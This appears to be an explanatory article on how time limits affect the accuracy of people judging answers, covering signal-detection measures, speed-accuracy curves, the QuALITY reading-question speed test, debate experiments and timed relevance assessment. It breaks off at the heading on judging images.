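# How Time Limits Affect the Accuracy of People Judging Answers

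## What is a speed-accuracy tradeoff, and how is it measured?

A speed-accuracy tradeoff is the loss of accuracy that comes with deciding faster. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) dates the first demonstration with choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. Much of the research since then concerns choices that take about a second or less. The tradeoff also matters to companies that build AI models, because they pay people to judge the models' answers, often under a time limit. Some of these judgments are used to test how good a model is. Others are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a second model imitating them, rate highly. A judge's mistake can therefore affect a model's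 reported score or how the model behaves.

Suppose a rater has three minutes to decide whether a model correctly answered a question about a long story. The story is about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model splits text into), roughly the length of the texts in QuALITY, a 2021 set of multiple-choice reading questions. Reading all of it would take perhaps 15 minutes. The rater can skim, search for a name, or judge whether the answer sounds plausible for such a story, but she must choose "right" or "wrong" when the three minutes run out. How much less accurate is she than she would be with the whole afternoon?

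### Scoring the judge

Measuring accuracy requires deciding which answers are right. Researchers score a judge against a gold label, the answer they treat as correct. Careful people working without a time limit usually set this label, but it can still be wrong. In *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, an experiment on how native Mandarin speakers judge sentences, participants accepted 47% of the sentences in one group that the researchers had designed to be unacceptable. A judge who disagrees with a doubtful label loses a point even if time pressure didn't cause the disagreement.

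Raw accuracy also needs two reference points. The chance level is the accuracy of pure guessing, 50% with two options and 25% with four. The ceiling is the accuracy that judges reach without a time limit, which may fall well short of 100% if the questions are hard or the labels are poor. Together they give the chance-corrected score:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level)

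The score divides how far accuracy exceeds chance under a time limit by how far it exceeds chance without one. A score of 0 means guessing, and 1 means judges did as well as they would without a limit. Suppose hurried judges get 70% right and unhurried judges get 90%. With two options, the score is 20/40, or 0.50. With four options, it is 45/65, or 0.69, so the same 70% reflects a much smaller loss. The score becomes unstable when accuracy without a limit is close to chance. If that accuracy is 60% with two options, a change of one percentage point in hurried accuracy moves the score by 0.1. The hurried and unhurried judges must also be comparable and answer the same questions, or the score will mix the effect of time with other differences.

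Accuracy depends partly on how readily a judge calls answers right. A judge who calls every answer right without reading it scores 50% when half of the answers are right and 80% when four in five are. Psychologists therefore separate this tendency, called acceptance bias, from sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity is written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The measure assumes that every answer gives the judge some impression of rightness, which is stronger on average for right answers, though the two groups overlap. Then d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, counted in standard deviations of those impressions. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the groups apart, and a d′ of 3 means the groups overlap only a little.

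Acceptance bias is a judge's readiness to call answers right, whatever their quality. A lenient judge accepts answers on a weaker impression than a strict one. If the two have the same sensitivity, the lenient judge accepts more of the right answers but also has a higher false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers accepted). Researchers estimate sensitivity and acceptance bias by comparing the false acceptance rate with the share of right answers accepted.

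### Imposed time and chosen time

Imposed time is the time an experimenter sets through a deadline or a limit on viewing. Chosen time is the time a judge takes when free to stop earlier. A log of how many seconds each rater spent on each answer records chosen time, so sorting it by duration doesn't show the effect of hurrying.

Suppose a rater judges 100 easy answers and 100 hard ones without a time limit. She spends one minute on each easy answer and gets 95% of them right, and four minutes on each hard one and gets 70% right. Because her longer judgments are less accurate, a manager reading her log might conclude that a one-minute cap would do no harm. Under the cap, she still gets 95% of the easy answers right but only 55% of the hard ones, and her overall accuracy drops from 82.5% to 75%. The manager could not have predicted this drop from the log, because it contained no hard answers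 judged in one minute. *Bayesian adaptive model estimation to solve the speed accuracy tradeoff problem* (2021) describes the same problem in laboratory data, where people without a limit tend to respond once they feel confident, so their records don't show how accurate quicker responses would be.

Real data on chosen time fit the example, but the overall relationship is less simple. In *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* (2019), an analysis of a computer-based reading assessment in many countries, students took longer on harder tasks, but skilled readers also took longer than weak ones. Task difficulty therefore links longer times with errors, while reading skill links them with correct answers, and the overall correlation depends on the mix of tasks and readers. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* (2019) describes studies in which the link between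 speed and success was positive, zero or negative. In one of them, slower work went with more success in problem solving but less in reading. The link also varies between items of the same kind. According to *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (2019), Goldhammer and colleagues repeatedly found that the link between taking longer and succeeding was more positive, or less negative, on difficult items than on easy ones.

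*Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people solved Raven's matrices, puzzles where the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern, with a limit of 10 minutes, a limit of 20 minutes or no limit. People spent longer on the harder puzzles and missed more of them, so more time went with more errors from puzzle to puzzle. But accuracy fell when the time limit was tighter. The researchers found no sign that the limit hurt accuracy more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Only the comparison between time limits is evidence about the effect of a deadline, because there the researchers set how much time people had.

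Even when all items are equally difficult, the correlation between response time and accuracy is not a reliable measure of the tradeoff. Heitz simulated an experiment with deadlines of 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds and set accuracy at 50%, 70% and 90% respectively. When he sorted the responses within each deadline by how long they took, accuracy rose, stayed flat or fell with time, depending only on whether he had made errors faster than correct responses, equally fast, or slower. Real participants make both faster and slower errors. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had participants judge the tilt of a striped patch under five degrees of speed pressure, from none to so extreme that performance was close to guessing. Sensitivity rose with each reduction in pressure. Yet errors were 38 milliseconds faster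 than correct responses in the "fast" condition and 51 milliseconds slower without speed pressure. Looking only at the response times people chose in the unpressured condition would therefore have linked slower responses with mistakes.

Heitz reviews the merits of several ways to impose time pressure. Telling people to hurry is easy but vague, because each person decides what hurrying means. Payoffs are more exact. In a scheme devised by the psychologist Paul Fitts, participants under pressure to be fast lost half a point for a correct but slow response and only a tenth of a point for a fast mistake. Fitts swapped the two penalties to encourage accuracy. With a deadline, people know how long they have. With a response signal, they must wait for a cue, often a tone, that comes at an unpredictable moment, and then respond at once. The rater with three minutes has a deadline, so she can plan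 for it, whereas a person waiting for a signal approaches every trial in the same way and gets cut off. Heitz reports that when Dambacher and Hübner ran both methods on the same people, the results agreed surprisingly well, with somewhat lower performance under response signals, but the task was simple and quick, with little to plan.

Comparisons between studies are weaker than either kind of evidence. If judges had one minute in one study and ten in another, the studies probably also differed in their texts, instructions and judges, and any of these could explain a gap in accuracy.

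### The speed-accuracy curve

When an experimenter imposes several different times, the results trace a speed-accuracy curve: accuracy or sensitivity plotted against the time allowed. The standard formula comes from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 paper *Speed-accuracy tradeoff and information processing dynamics*, and Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, give it in this form:

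d′(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t above δ, and 0 before that

Here t is the time allowed. The onset δ is the time when judgments first become better than guessing. The ceiling λ is the sensitivity the judge approaches with unlimited time. The rate β determines how quickly sensitivity rises toward that ceiling, with the remaining gap shrinking to about 37% of its previous size every 1/β seconds.

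The Mandarin experiment is an example of how researchers collect the points. Each sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time, at 0.6 seconds per word. A series of 18 tones, 350 milliseconds apart, began with the last word. At every tone, the participant had to press a key for "acceptable" or "unacceptable", switching keys if their opinion had changed. Each tone gave one imposed time, and the series covered about six seconds.

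Measuring all three parameters is useful because results from a single time limit can mislead. Heitz and Engle compared people with high and low working memory capacity on naming the middle letter in a string, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the difficult strings, both groups started to beat chance at the same time and reached the same maximum accuracy, but the high-capacity group's accuracy rose faster. An experimenter who had tested only a very short or a very long deadline would have found no difference between the groups.

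In an invented example, λ = 3, β = 1/60 per second, δ = 15 seconds, and half of the answers are right. A judge without acceptance bias draws the line midway between the two average impressions, d′/2 from each. Accuracy then equals Φ(d′/2), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/2.

| Time allowed | Sensitivity d′ | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0 | 50% | 0 |
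| 45 seconds | 1.18 | 72% | 0.51 |
| 75 seconds | 1.90 | 83% | 0.76 |
| 180 seconds | 2.81 | 92% | 0.97 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 93% | 1 |

Accuracy rises 22 percentage points in the first half-minute after the onset, but only 9 in the 105 seconds between the third row and the fourth. Cutting the limit from 180 seconds to 90 lowers this judge's accuracy by about 6 points, and cutting it again to 45 lowers it by another 14. These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If they held for the rater with the long story, she would be nearly as accurate after three minutes as after an afternoon. If the rate were a fifth as fast, at 1/300 per second, and the other values stayed the same, her accuracy after three minutes would be 74%.

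Wickelgren wrote that the formula should be "taken solely as an example", since nobody knew the true form for any mental process. Ivanoff and colleagues quote that warning and add that real measurements sometimes rise slowly near the onset, where the formula rises abruptly. The researchers in the Mandarin experiment dropped two of their twenty participants because an S-shaped curve seemed to fit those two better. Rafiei and Rahnev found that d′ rose roughly in a straight line with average response time across their five conditions, but they expected the line to flatten if they had forced people to respond even more slowly.

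The usual explanation for such curves is that people accumulate evidence over time. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, review the best-known version, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978. A tally starts between two boundaries, one for each response. Each moment adds a noisy bit of evidence that moves the tally up or down, and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. Good evidence moves the tally quickly toward the correct side. A person in a hurry sets the boundaries closer together, which saves time but means a short run of misleading noise can cause an error. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with a random walk in which each step has a 55% chance of going the right way. With the boundaries ten steps from the start, the standard arithmetic for such walks gives 88% correct responses after an average of 76 steps; with the boundaries six steps away, it gives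 77% after 32. Heitz explains that when the experimenter cuts the process short with a signal, the person has to respond based on the partial evidence accumulated so far.

This account also explains why the time people choose to take is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Fast and slow errors* (2018) explains that in the simplest version, speed pressure lowers accuracy, but within any one condition quick responses are exactly as accurate as slow ones. The account is incomplete even for simple choices. Rafiei and Rahnev could not reproduce their results by letting speed pressure move only the boundaries, and the fit was still imperfect when they let every parameter vary. Brain-imaging studies and recordings from monkeys in Heitz's review also suggest that pressure changes more than the amount of evidence required for a decision.

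### Why reading may be different

Ratcliff and McKoon restrict their model to single-stage, two-choice decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and they explicitly exclude reasoning tasks. Judging an answer about a story takes far longer and has at least two stages, since the judge must first find the relevant passage and then weigh it. The Mandarin experiment comes closer to this because it used language and involved six seconds of judging, but its participants, too, saw all the evidence on screen before the timing started, so they didn't have to search for it.

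Searching could produce a similar curve for a different reason. Suppose a judge can only guess until she finds the decisive passage, and from then on judges at her ceiling of 93%. Suppose also that after the first 15 seconds, one in sixty of the judges still searching finds the passage each second. After 75 seconds, about 63% of them have found it, and their combined accuracy is about 77%, compared with 83% in the table. The average rises smoothly over time toward the same ceiling, even though each judge's accuracy jumps to 93% as soon as she finds the passage.

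Psychologists once proposed that quick choices were a similar mixture of guesses and informed responses, but that explanation proved incomplete. Heitz describes a 1973 experiment that ruled out fast guesses by letting people respond only on a cue, and accuracy still rose with time. The idea is worth reconsidering for reading, because people who run out of time before finding the relevant passage have to guess. If evidence accumulates gradually, hurrying makes every judgment a little less reliable. But if the main limit is the time needed to search, some hurried judgments are as good as unhurried ones, the rest are random guesses, and the judge may well know which are which. A button for "I did not find it" might then recover much of the accuracy lost to the time limit.

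Judges can also change their method when the time limit changes. A rater with fifteen minutes may read the story from the start, but with three minutes she may search for keywords, and with thirty seconds she may judge the answer by its tone. A smooth line through the points measured at these limits would not describe any of these methods, because each point would come from a different one. There is some evidence of such switching in slower tasks. In the experiment with Raven's matrices, time pressure affected how much people used constructive matching, which means working out the missing piece before looking at the options.

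People who do well under one time limit don't necessarily do well under another. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (2023) cites studies in which ability under a time limit correlated only moderately with ability without one. A company that picks its raters with an untimed test and then gives them three minutes per answer may therefore miss the people who would do best under that limit.

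## How fast does accuracy fall when people must judge from a long text?

People who had 45 seconds to answer a question about a text of roughly 5,000 tokens chose the right one of four answers 48% of the time, compared with 91% for people who read the whole text. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected both figures while building *QuALITY*, a set of reading questions. They wanted questions that an AI model couldn't answer by finding a single sentence, so they tried each one on people who only had time to skim and search.

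### The 45-second test

Each judge first saw a question and four answers, and could take as long as she liked to read them. She then pressed a button to reveal the text, and had 40 seconds to skim it or use the browser's search function. After that, the text disappeared and she had five seconds to pick an answer. Judges could submit early. If a judge picked nothing, Pang and colleagues marked the question wrong. Five judges tried each question. The ten questions in a batch came from different texts, so what a judge read for one question didn't help her with the next.

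Individual judges got 48.2% of the questions right, and their earnings are consistent with that figure. A right answer paid $0.20, and the average bonus for a batch of ten questions was $1.03, or about 5.15 right answers. One question in each batch was an easy check on effort, and judges got 83.8% of those right. Excluding the check question leaves 4.31 right answers out of nine, or 47.9%.

Some check questions needed only one search, such as looking up a quotation to see who said it. Judges still missed about one in six, so part of the loss of accuracy in the speed test probably comes from slips and running out of time, no matter how easy the text is to search.

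People from the same pool of 45 could also answer the questions without a time limit. Each judge read one whole text and then answered all 20 questions about it, which took about 50 to 60 minutes by the judges' own estimates. Individual judges agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the chance-corrected score of the judges limited to 45 seconds is (48.2 − 25) / (91.2 − 25), or 0.35. The time limit reduced accuracy above chance by about two-thirds.

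Some of that gap has other causes. Unhurried judges earned $0.50 for a right answer, compared with $0.20 for hurried judges. Pang and colleagues also dropped unhurried judges whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round, and collected new answers when a judge disagreed with a text's question writers too often. The gold label was the majority vote of the unhurried judges and the question's writer, so those judges helped set the label used to score them. These factors probably raise the 91.2% a little. To get a cleaner estimate, the researchers gave 367 questions to three new people each, whose votes had no effect on the label. The majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. This result supports the labels, but it measures groups of three, so the 91.2% is a fairer comparison for individual hurried judges.

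### What can anyone do in 40 seconds?

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used the same questions in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* and estimated that reading a 5,000-word story takes 15 to 30 minutes, or 167 to 333 words a minute. At that speed, a person reads 111 to 222 words in 40 seconds, which is 2% to 4% of the story.

Suppose one short stretch of the story contains the answer, and a judge starts reading at a random point and guesses if she doesn't come across it. Her chance-corrected score would be roughly 0.02 to 0.04. The hurried judges scored 0.35, so nearly all of their success came from something other than reading in order. They may have searched for the right names or picked the answer that sounded most plausible.

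The second possibility is a real concern with these questions, because the best AI model that saw only the questions and answers, without the text, got 43.3% right. That model had trained on thousands of similar questions, so it could have learned the writers' habits, while a person new to the task would not have had that chance. But if people could guess that well, the text would have added only about five percentage points to the hurried judges' accuracy, and their chance-corrected score would be 0.10. Pang and colleagues didn't test people without the text, so nobody knows how much of the hurried judges' 48.2% accuracy came from looking at it.

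Judges also improved greatly with practice, from 39.5% right in the first of six rounds to 58.4% in the last, under the same time limit. Corrected for chance, their accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.50. Pang and colleagues think the judges found better ways to search. The questions changed between rounds and some new writers joined partway through, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. But the writers were getting feedback and bonuses for questions that hurried judges missed, which should have made later rounds harder.

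The two conditions differed less in time per question than they seem to. An hour for 20 questions is three minutes per question, including the reading. Twenty attempts of 45 seconds each add up to 15 minutes, long enough for a fast reader to read the whole story once. A rater has to read the story only once, however many answers about it she judges. The rater in the earlier example had three minutes to judge one answer about a long story, so she could do little more than search it. If she had twenty answers about the same story to judge, three minutes each would let her read all of it first.

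### Which questions defeated hurried judges?

Pang and colleagues used the speed test to sort their questions. They put a question in the HARD subset if most of the five hurried judges missed it, and otherwise counted it as EASY. Of the 6,737 questions in the final set, 49.9% were HARD.

HARD questions are defined as those that hurried judges missed, so citing them as evidence that time pressure does more damage on difficult questions would be circular. The sorting is also noisy. If half of all hurried people would get a question right, five votes are equally likely to put it in HARD or EASY. The subset can still show whether the questions that hurried judges missed have anything else in common.

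The HARD questions were somewhat harder even for people with plenty of time. By majority vote, unhurried judges missed 10.9% of the HARD questions and 3.0% of the EASY ones. They were also a little less likely to call a HARD question answerable and unambiguous (92.8%, against 95.1% for EASY). So a few of the errors that hurried judges made on HARD questions may be due to flawed questions or incorrect labels.

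The share of questions that were HARD varied little with the question's first word. It was 52% for questions beginning with "what", 50% for "why" and 47% for "who". The share was highest, at 60%, for questions such as "how many" and "how long", but there were only 126 of those.

The researchers also sorted a random 500 questions by the reasoning they required. Questions that asked for a description, such as of a character's feelings, made up 35% of the HARD questions and 31% of the EASY ones. For questions about symbolism or interpretation, the shares were 30% and 25%. Both differences are consistent with skimmers finding facts more easily than meanings, but gaps of that size often arise by chance in a sample of 500. Questions about reasons and causes made up a slightly smaller share of the HARD questions than of the EASY ones. The most uneven split was among the 15 questions that asked the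 judge to finish a phrase, where only three were HARD; a judge can find the right place in the text for these by searching for the phrase.

In the dataset, "What is Russell's greatest fear?" was labeled EASY and "How does Sara feel about the Chevrolet ad?" was labeled HARD. A judge can presumably find the ad within seconds by searching for "Chevrolet", but still has to work out how Sara feels about it.

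Unhurried judges also estimated how much of the text a person needs to answer each question. They said at least a third was needed in 26.1% of ratings for HARD questions and 21.7% for EASY ones. They said at least a long paragraph or two was needed in 81.3% of ratings for HARD questions and 73.9% for EASY ones. If those estimates are right, a majority of hurried judges answered many questions correctly despite having little time to read all the text needed.

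The kind of text mattered much more than the kind of question. The share of HARD questions was 54.7% for fiction from Project Gutenberg, 40.0% for articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 26.2% for the remaining nonfiction. The sources differ in length as well as genre, so the cause isn't clear. General knowledge may help a hurried judge rule out answers about the real economy but not about an invented planet.

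These questions are also unusually hard for hurried judges, because the writers were trying to make them so. A writer earned an extra $1.20 for each question that most hurried judges got wrong, provided that most unhurried judges agreed with the writer's answer and found the question clear. The drop from 91.2% to 48.2% is therefore probably larger than it would be for ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

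### Changing the limit from 60 to 120 seconds

Measuring how quickly accuracy recovers when judges get more time requires more than one limit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried three limits in a pilot, using questions from a draft of QuALITY. Their main aim was to find out whether written arguments help a judge who hasn't read the text.

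The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and one wrong one. They kept a wrong answer only if at least three of the five judges in the speed test had picked it, or if more than half of the people who had read the full text considered it the most tempting. Removing the easily dismissed answers makes the two-option version harder than it sounds.

In the main experiment, 194 people had 90 seconds with the text, then up to 30 seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. Three people judged each question in each of three conditions. The first condition showed only the text. The second added snippets, short quotations that writers had picked to support each answer. The third also added a written argument for each answer. The accuracies below appear to describe these 194 judges, not the pilot group. Parrish and colleagues split the accuracies by which people had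 found the wrong answer tempting.

| Judges saw | Wrong answer tempted both hurried and full readers | Hurried readers only | Full readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Text and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Text, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the first column. Weighting the columns accordingly gives an overall accuracy of 65% to 69% with the text alone, about 73% with snippets, and about 71% with both snippets and arguments.

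Parrish and colleagues had expected the answers that fooled hurried readers to lower accuracy the most here too, since these judges were also in a hurry. Instead, those answers lowered it the least when judges saw only the text, and the researchers had no compelling explanation. Luck may be part of the reason, because if three out of five judges happened to choose an answer, fewer of the next five will choose it on average.

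The pilot used 55 people, with five judges per question. In the first round, judges had 60 seconds. Some complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so in the second round the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions. In the third round, judges had 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 seconds for the other half.

Doubling the time limit changed accuracy very little. Parrish and colleagues published the pilot results as a bar chart without percentages, and their two descriptions of the results don't quite match. In the main text, they write that varying the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made "virtually no difference" and that people were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In an appendix, they write that accuracy increased with longer limits, most clearly when judges saw only the text. Either way, the differences were small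 compared with the 19 points that separated the first and last rounds of the QuALITY speed test.

### Why didn't the extra time help?

Many judges may have finished before the limit mattered. In the main experiment, the median time was 69 seconds with the text alone, 54 with snippets and 57 with arguments, all well below 90. Raising the limit to two minutes doesn't help someone who stops after one.

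Pay is one likely reason the judges stopped. A judge earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a right answer. The researchers estimated that someone who spends 90 seconds per question in total and gets 65% right earns $16.40 an hour. If she spent two minutes per question and got every one right, she would earn $16.50, so the extra 30 seconds would raise her hourly pay by only $0.10.

A later experiment suggests that some judges use more time when they have it. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) allowed judges up to five minutes with the text in its own pilot. The better half of the judges took a median of 117 seconds, and a quarter of them took more than 195. They had already spent about two minutes on arguments or snippets. A two-minute limit would have cut off nearly half of them, so early finishing doesn't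 fully explain a flat result at 120 seconds.

In the 90-second experiment, people who took longer on average were no more accurate than quicker people. People chose how long to take, so this result can't show whether a longer limit would have helped. Skipped questions can also distort comparisons of response time and accuracy. In *EMemBench* (2026), researchers asked people about events in games and grouped the answers by response time into 15-second bands, up to a minute. When people had to answer from memory, the fastest band scored badly because many people in it had skipped the question immediately.

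A different explanation for the flat result is that searching soon stops helping. A judge can search for the names in the question and the distinctive words in both answers within the first half-minute or so. After that, she can only read, and in another 30 seconds she can read only 83 to 167 words. Finding matching words also doesn't show which answer is right. Pang and colleagues found that choosing the answer with the largest share of its words in the text was right only 26.6% of the time with four options, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

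The results with snippets partly support this explanation. Judges shown these relevant quotations were about six points more accurate, and their median time fell by 15 seconds, but they still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Finding the right passage was therefore only part of the problem. In the simple model of searching described earlier, a judge who finds the decisive passage immediately performs as well as she ever will. That doesn't seem to hold here, though the test is imperfect because writers had picked half of the snippets to support wrong answers.

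It's also possible that two minutes is far too short. At the reading speeds above, a judge covers 333 to 667 words in 120 seconds, or 7% to 13% of a 5,000-word story. Parrish and colleagues doubted this explanation because they would have expected more variation between judges if people were rushing. That objection seems weak, because even a judge who reads twice as fast as another gets through only a small part of the story, so both would still depend on searching.

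Judges also had the 60-second limit only in the first two rounds and the 120-second limit only in the third, so the effect of the limit can't be fully separated from the effect of the round. The main judges improved by about four points as they went along, which should have favored the longer limit and makes the lack of a clear benefit more striking. But the writers were improving too. After each round they learned which arguments had worked, and they earned $0.50 whenever a judge picked the wrong answer they had argued for. More persuasive arguments in the third round could have canceled out a benefit from the extra time. That could only happen where judges saw the writers' snippets or arguments, and the benefit of longer limits was clearest where judges saw neither. However, the judges' practice alone could also have produced that pattern.

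Comparing 60 with 90 seconds within the second round, or 90 with 120 within the third, avoids most of this problem. The researchers describe the gain from raising the limit to 90 seconds as very small. Most plausibly, an extra half-minute or minute helps little when someone has run out of things to search for and can't read the story. An extra ten minutes might still help more.

### From 45 seconds to no limit

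The table below adds two results with a five-minute limit. All of the scores use 91.2% as the ceiling.

| Limit | Judges saw | Options | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Text | 4 | 48.2% | 0.35 | Pang and colleagues |
| 90 seconds | Text | 2 | about 67% | 0.41 | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn |
| 90 seconds | Text and snippets | 2 | about 73% | 0.56 | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn |
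| 5 minutes | Text | 4 | 48.6% | 0.36 | Bowman and colleagues |
| 5 minutes | Text and snippets | 2 | 78.8% | 0.70 | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn |
| None | Text | 4 | 91.2% | 1 | Pang and colleagues |

Only the first and last rows compare time limits within one pool of judges and one set of questions. The other rows differ in their judges, questions, pay and number of options, and any of these could affect accuracy more than the time limit does.

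The two-option scores are probably too high because they assume unhurried judges are 91.2% accurate. Nobody measured unhurried judges with two options, but they would presumably do better than that, since there are fewer wrong answers to choose. If their accuracy were 96%, the score for 90 seconds with the text alone would drop from 0.41 to 0.37.

Judges in the two-turn study could decline to answer. They were right on 74.8% of the questions, wrong on 17.1%, and abstained on 8.0%. The table counts half of the abstentions as right, the share expected from guessing. These judges were also the 16 of 32 freelancers who had been most accurate in the pilot, so we can't attribute their lead over the 90-second judges to the extra time.

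The unaided five-minute score comes from only four people. They earned no bonus for correct answers, and their five minutes included the time they spent reading the question. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89%. Including that person would raise the average to about 57% and the chance-corrected score to 0.48.

Even with those caveats, the points are hard to fit to the smooth curve used for quick laboratory choices. If the chance-corrected score rose along such a curve from the moment the text appeared and reached 0.35 at 45 seconds, it would close 35% of the remaining gap every 45 seconds. It would then reach 0.58 at 90 seconds and 0.94 at five minutes. That last score means getting about 87% of four-option questions right, but the four unaided readers got 48.6%.

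One possibility is that those four were much weaker or less motivated than the people in the speed test, who had passed a qualifying exam and had months of questions to practice on. The other is that the curve has a long flat stretch. Judges would gain a lot in the first minute by searching and ruling out implausible answers, gain very little for several minutes, and then improve again once they had time to read a large part of the story.

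A rough calculation makes the flat stretch plausible. Suppose again that the answer is in one place, and that a judge reads from the beginning without searching. Her chance-corrected score then equals the share of the story she has read. She needs 5 to 10 minutes to reach the 0.35 that searching gives in 45 seconds, and for most of that time she would score higher by searching. She would need even longer on questions that depend on several parts of the story. By this estimate, most of the recovery comes after five minutes, and more slowly than in the first minute. Nobody has measured accuracy on these questions at limits longer than five minutes.

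Some newer studies include people who spent between 2 and 20 minutes with long documents, but none of them varies the time limit. In *LongBench v2* (2024), experts answered four-option questions and could reply "I don't know" if a question took them more than 15 minutes. They took a median of 7.0 minutes on 15 questions about financial reports and got 40% right. On 15 questions about networks of linked facts, they took a median of 6.2 minutes and got 87% right. These results are hard to compare because the experts chose their own times and the two sets of questions have little in common. The texts were also roughly 10 to 25 times as long as a QuALITY story. According to *E2LLM* (2024), C was the right answer to about 30% of the 503 questions in LongBench v2, so a person who always picked C would beat the 25% expected from random guessing.

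In *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), participants also chose their own times, which covered a similar range. Six groups each reviewed 50 questions and answers about financial documents, averaging between 2 and 11 minutes per question. The slowest group scored 92.0 out of 100 for correctness and completeness, and the fastest scored 75.0. The second slowest, at 10 minutes per question, scored 0.0, which suggests a problem with the task or the scoring rather than with the time. The groups also worked in two languages and on different kinds of documents.

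*JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people evaluating answers to legal questions to stop after 20 minutes, "even if you feel like more time is necessary". Some evaluations included documents over 100 pages long, which the instructions allowed people to skim and search. This is close to the work of a real rater, but everyone had the same time limit, so the results can't show how accurate people would have been with 10 minutes or an hour.

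An experiment to fill this gap would randomly assign comparable judges to 5, 10 or 20 minutes, or to no limit, on the same stories. Each judge should get only one question per story. If judges answered twenty, as in the untimed version of QuALITY, their reading time would be spread over all twenty questions, and the time per question would not measure how long a single careful judgment takes.

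## When do short limits cost little, and can many quick judgments replace a slow one?

Deciding whether a document is relevant to a search is a common judgment that takes seconds rather than minutes. Researchers need tens of thousands of these decisions to test search engines, so saving ten seconds on each helps them a lot. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) found that a time limit, surprisingly, improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

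### Judging documents in 3 to 60 seconds

In the first experiment in Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, paid online judges in the United States and India read a description of what someone was searching for, then rated eight documents on a four-level scale from not relevant to highly relevant. They had no time limit. The median judgment took 13 seconds in both countries. The average was about 25 seconds, because a few people took as long as ten minutes.

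The second experiment used new topics and documents, and each document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds. Judges could answer before it disappeared or afterwards from memory. Five people judged each document. Maddalena compared their majority vote with existing labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Everyone saw the two 30-second documents first and the two 3-second documents last, so the effect of the time limit is mixed up with the effect of practice. The first experiment allows a rough correction for practice, because Maddalena also reported its results by position. The "no limit" columns below average the kappas for the same two positions.

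| Limit | Position | U.S., limited | U.S., no limit | India, limited | India, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1–2 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 15 seconds | 3–4 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 7 seconds | 5–6 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 7–8 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Only the 3-second limit shows a clear loss in both countries. The other gaps are all below 0.1, which is too small to mean much when the kappas for single positions in the untimed experiment ranged from 0.34 to 0.67. In the first U.S. column, judges seem to do better with 15 seconds than with 30, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Maddalena attributes it to learning, and U.S. judges also did worst on their first two documents when they had no limit.

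The times people chose in the first experiment help explain this. A 30-second limit would have interrupted about a fifth of the U.S. judgments and a 15-second limit a little under half, but the 3-second limit, the one that hurt accuracy, would have interrupted more than 90%.

On this evidence, limits of 7 or 15 seconds did little harm. The stronger claim, that limits help, comes from the whole series of four experiments. Maddalena suggests that too much time may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. That explanation is about paid online work and might not apply to a motivated expert.

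*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) avoided the problem with the order by balancing it across participants. They judged either full documents or paragraph-long excerpts, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports that, among 60 participants, the 15-second limit made judging faster without significantly affecting its quality. An experiment of that size could miss a small loss in quality. It also didn't measure how a 60-second limit compares with unlimited time, because every judgment had a limit.

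Rahbariasl found that people made judgments from excerpts as well as they did from full documents, and in most cases better, while taking significantly less time. An algorithm had picked the part of each document that looked most relevant to the search. Participants liked the excerpts best when they had 60 seconds. A company can therefore get faster judgments without hurrying anyone by showing judges the relevant evidence. This works less well when the judge must interpret the evidence. The people who saw snippets of a QuALITY story still missed more than a quarter of the questions.

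### Judging images in a fraction of a second

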